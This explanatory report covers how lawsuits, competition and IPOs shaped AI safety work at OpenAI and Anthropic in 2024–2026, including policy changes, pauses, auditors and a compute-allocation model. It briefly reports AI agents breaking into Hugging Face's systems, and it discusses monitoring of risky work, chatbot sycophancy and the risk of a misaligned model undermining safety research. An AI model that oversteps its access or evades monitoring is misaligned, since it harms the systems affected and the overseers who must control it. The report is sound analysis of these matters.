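In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters that users can befriend or romance. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI.

OpenAI had begun studying the subject before it faced that second suit. In March 2025, after the suit against Character.AI, OpenAI and MIT published an experiment in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, although the experiment could not show that heavy use was the cause. Strauss and colleagues found this kind of post-deployment research to be rare.

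The company's safety work on mental health became much more visible after the parents sued. According to The Decoder, the company updated its model in October 2025 to recognize people in crisis and calm the conversation, and said it would work more closely with psychologists. That month it also estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a figure that no outsider could have calculated. In December it offered up to $2 million in grants for outside research on AI and mental health.

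In 2026 OpenAI concentrated on young users. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) describes safety rules that OpenAI released in March for other companies to build into their products. By July the company was estimating users' ages, reminding teenagers to take breaks, and alerting parents to signs of self-harm. In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), it also promised more research on healthy use. TechRepublic reported in *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) that a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers began to reach users on August 18, and warned that the age estimates and automatic protections still had limits.

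The timing suggests that the lawsuits sped up this work, though press coverage and pressure from politicians came at the same time. Most of the work was engineering and product design, and there is less evidence that OpenAI's research changed direction. On November 10, 2026, one of the nine latest items on OpenAI's *Safety* news page was about teenagers, while most of the others covered cybersecurity, misuse, misalignment or new models. A news page is a poor measure of research, but this one fits a pattern in which lawsuits lead to remedies faster than they lead to evidence of whether those remedies work.

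Outside researchers may be moving faster. Bo and colleagues describe a recent increase in large experiments on emotional reliance and on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with users. The publication counts stop in 2025 and would miss any such studies in psychology or general science journals.

In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, child-safety advocates Torney and Radesky say a separate version for minors is the right direction, but ask for evidence that its protections work. OpenAI holds most of the records that could provide it, including those showing how often the system mistakes a teenager for an adult and what happens after it alerts a parent.

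## Competition and the cost of safeguards at AI companies

Some safeguards, such as reminding teenagers to take breaks, cost OpenAI little. Others can delay a new model, use up compute that customers would have paid for, or lose the company a contract, and a rival that skips them can use the time to catch up. In 2026 AI companies had record sums to spend on safety, but they were also racing each other and preparing to sell shares to the public.

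### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document describing a company's finances and risks before it first sells shares to the public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts the cash at $122 billion. Either cash figure is roughly ten times what General Motors spent on Cruise. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

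Anthropic has also promised to spend about $800 billion on compute. Tully describes seven contracts worth $630 billion and reports that the company can't cancel about 70 percent of them by value, or $441 billion. It has to pay for that capacity even if customers stop buying. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, so it is counting on sales to keep growing. Fixed bills this large make delaying a product more expensive, much as debt does. But Anthropic is not short of cash, and it made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter.

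Safety is part of Anthropic's appeal to investors. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) links its legal form, a public benefit corporation, to its commitment to AI safety. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can appoint most of the directors. This could protect managers if shareholders object to an expensive safeguard. But the protection depends heavily on the founders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

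One of Anthropic's restrictions has already harmed its business with the government. The company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that other customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

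Anthropic's prospectus has 94 pages of risk factors, in which the company warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. Anthropic also warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident, in which case compulsory insurance would not be enough.

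A company's list of risks is weak evidence that it is working on them, because lawyers include such warnings to protect the company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to look like a normal company.

The prospectus is not known to disclose a safety budget. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes the prospectus's description of Anthropic's compute as "a single, fungible pool," which the company allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. Safety is not listed separately, so investors can't tell from this description how much compute safety research receives.

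### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of conditional promises, in September 2023. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to add stricter protections against misuse and theft before going further. It called each set of protections an AI Safety Level. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that this system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the promise as covering both development and release.

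Under the policy, certain safety problems could delay a launch, as they might under a regulator. Anthropic (2026) later said the policy had pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. It began using the third level of protection in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. Anthropic was judging its own policy, but its account describes a plausible case of crowding in.

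On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that no longer promises to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what other companies do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that all leading developers protect their most capable models against theft by well-resourced attackers, but promises only that Anthropic will complete ambitious security research of its own. The company also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a safety roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments.

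Anthropic eased its safety restrictions mainly because of competition. It argued that if one careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead."

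Anthropic gave other reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had supported a long laboratory trial to learn whether its models helped people with biological work, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. One company might also be unable to build the protections needed at the higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible." It could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

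Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

1. It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
2. It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good.

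The first promise closely follows the logic of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outside observers concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and some decided that no AI company's voluntary commitment was worth anything. He also relays the question of why any other company should make such a promise if Anthropic can't.

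Anthropic's argument has some force, because a pause by one of several equal rivals might do little to reduce total risk. But competitors were already racing when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when keeping it is hard. The company wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before competition forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. A shortage of money doesn't explain the decision, since investors supplied $110.8 billion in the first half of the same year.

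In February, Anthropic changed the extent to which safety work could delay a product. This did not clearly crowd out safety work. No published figure shows that Anthropic did less of it afterward, and the risk reports required some new work. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions since February, so outsiders also have to keep checking which promises still apply.

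### OpenAI's pause

In August 2026, a month after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI accepted delays that few AI companies had accepted before. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models closest to release. During the pause, staff strengthened OpenAI's research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and ran smaller ones to test its safeguards.

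The break-in was one of two causes. The other was that on August 7, because of strong results in internal tests, OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. The framework had been in place since 2023, so rules written before the accident helped determine the response to it.

OpenAI also began closer monitoring of its riskiest work, which adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers. This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent of compute that the company promised its Superalignment team in 2023. If the monitored work used a quarter of OpenAI's compute, total compute use would rise by about 5 percent. OpenAI said it would not charge customers for the monitoring, but the compute used for it still can't serve customers or train models.

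Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. This was consistent with its February policy, which was to delay alone only if it had a clear lead or all its rivals had strong protections. A two-week pause at one rival would hardly have met either condition.

OpenAI and Anthropic also told customers different things about safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that at the start of September, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it. Anthropic, which was about to publish its prospectus, said its new models would interrupt medical and biological questions 85 percent less often, and that some users would see about 60 percent fewer interruptions over cybersecurity.

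An AI company can interrupt fewer conversations without weakening protection. Suppose its classifier stops 100 conversations, 10 of them dangerous. A better classifier might stop only 15, including the same 10, which would cut interruptions by 85 percent and leave safety unchanged. Another might also stop 15 but miss five of the 10 dangerous ones, which would make safety worse. Customers notice false alarms but can't count the misses, so competition for customers rewards both changes equally.

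### Slowing down together

A company that won't pause alone might pause if its rivals did too. In June 2026, days after confidentially filing to sell shares, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that competitors worldwide agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing," or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. The proposal required nothing of Anthropic unless others accepted it, but this condition follows from the company's argument that pausing alone would not work, so it doesn't make the proposal insincere.

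Other proposals are more specific about what companies should do with the extra time. Gan describes one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It would reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect, limit which models companies could use for research, and cap risk each month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for using the time gained for safety research.

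Agreements between AI companies to slow down may be illegal. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they sell, because customers then pay more or get less. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that makes the Grok chatbot. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Leaders who make similar statements may just hold similar opinions, so the subscribers will need to show that the companies made an agreement.

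Even an unsuccessful suit can make companies' lawyers nervous about safety talks. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for such talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

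Sellers of custom DNA agreed in 2009 to screen their orders, which added a cost to each sale but did not limit how much anyone could sell. AI companies could probably agree on shared tests or security standards with less legal risk than on a slower pace of development, although a pause may be the only way to gain time for research that can't be rushed. A government could also require all of them to slow down, without an agreement among competitors.

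### Outside assessors and White House deadlines

Companies have been more willing to let outsiders check their work than to slow it down. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company, even if its rivals don't. Anthropic would adopt the other proposals for pacing AI development only if the whole industry did. This may be because evaluators take up some staff time and may embarrass the company, but don't stop it from training its next model.

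Anthropic's February policy also calls for outside experts to review its risk reports in certain circumstances. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, who see a version with few or no redactions and publish their criticisms. They must keep trade secrets confidential, but Anthropic can't stop them from publishing concerns about its conduct. In February it said its current models did not yet require such a review, though it was running trials.

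Access to unpublished evidence can help outside assessors find weaknesses that a company's public report doesn't show. In an early example, METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

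The federal government then set common deadlines for all the largest companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

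A common deadline removes some of the disadvantage of acting first, but it doesn't guarantee that the new teams will do much. A company and its critics can even disagree about whether a team exists, as they did over OpenAI's Preparedness team. The auditors will also start before the government has settled the minimum standards, so at first they may have to decide for themselves what to check. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline risks harming its relations with the White House more than incurring a legal penalty.

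### Who should give up the compute

If companies use more compute for safety, they have to take it from something else. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares taking it from serving customers with taking it from capability research, the work that makes models more powerful.

The model covers a period in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. In the basic scenario, this period lasts 18 months, and the company gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. Research slows less than proportionally when it loses compute, so halving its share slows it by about 29 percent.

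Suppose the company wants to double safety research to 10 percent. Gan's equations then give the following results.

| Who pays | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Length of the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (basic scenario) | 50% | 5% | 45% | 18 months |
| Customers | 50% | 10% | 40% | 18 months |
| Capability research | 45% | 10% | 45% | About 18.6 months |

Taking compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives. But it exposes the world to each dangerous level for longer and makes customers wait longer for the finished AI. Gan assumes that a regulator wants to minimize the chance of catastrophe, subject to limits on how much service customers lose and how late any advance arrives.

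Whether safety compute should come from customers or capability research depends largely on how much of the research compute can serve customers at the end of the period, when the company no longer needs it for capability research. If all of it can, the customers' share rises from 45 percent to 95 percent. They then lose a lot from delay, so taking the safety compute from them at the start is the smaller sacrifice. If none of it can, their share stays at 45 percent, they lose less from delay, and capability research should give up some compute as well. In the basic scenario, the dividing line is a customer share of 63.5 percent after the period ends.

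The case for taking compute from capability research rather than from customers is stronger when a safety program is large, because each further cut in service hurts customers more than the last. If the regulator allows customers to lose three times as much service as in the basic scenario, taking compute from research does less harm, whatever happens to the research compute afterward.

A company that already spends most of its compute on research can also slow down more cheaply. Gan finds that capability research becomes the cheaper source of compute when it takes more than 64 percent of the total. One leading developer's 2026 accounts put at least 73 percent of its compute spending outside serving paying customers. If all of that went to capability research, the developer would be above Gan's threshold, but some of it may have gone to safety research and internal use, so the share for capability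 research could be lower.

Safety research helps most when it comes early, because the knowledge then reduces every later danger. An early program that customers pay for reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent, depending on how high the chance is without extra safety work. Also allowing cuts to capability research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point, as long as the program stays at its basic size.

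These percentages follow from Gan's assumptions, and the model can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Gan assumes that safety research reliably produces useful knowledge and that the danger ends when the period does. If the research doesn't produce that knowledge, or AI remains dangerous afterward, the benefit could be much smaller. Regulators would also need to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is difficult because some work does both. A company could relabel projects without changing them, as the agencies that counted nanotechnology research sometimes did by accident.

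The model includes only one company and represents its rivals with a limit on delay. In a real race, a company may lose its lead if it takes compute from capability research. If it takes compute from customers instead, it may lose them to a competitor and have less revenue for buying compute. OpenAI risked its lead when it paused training in August. It also promised not to bill customers for its monitoring, which avoided the most visible form of the risk of losing them.
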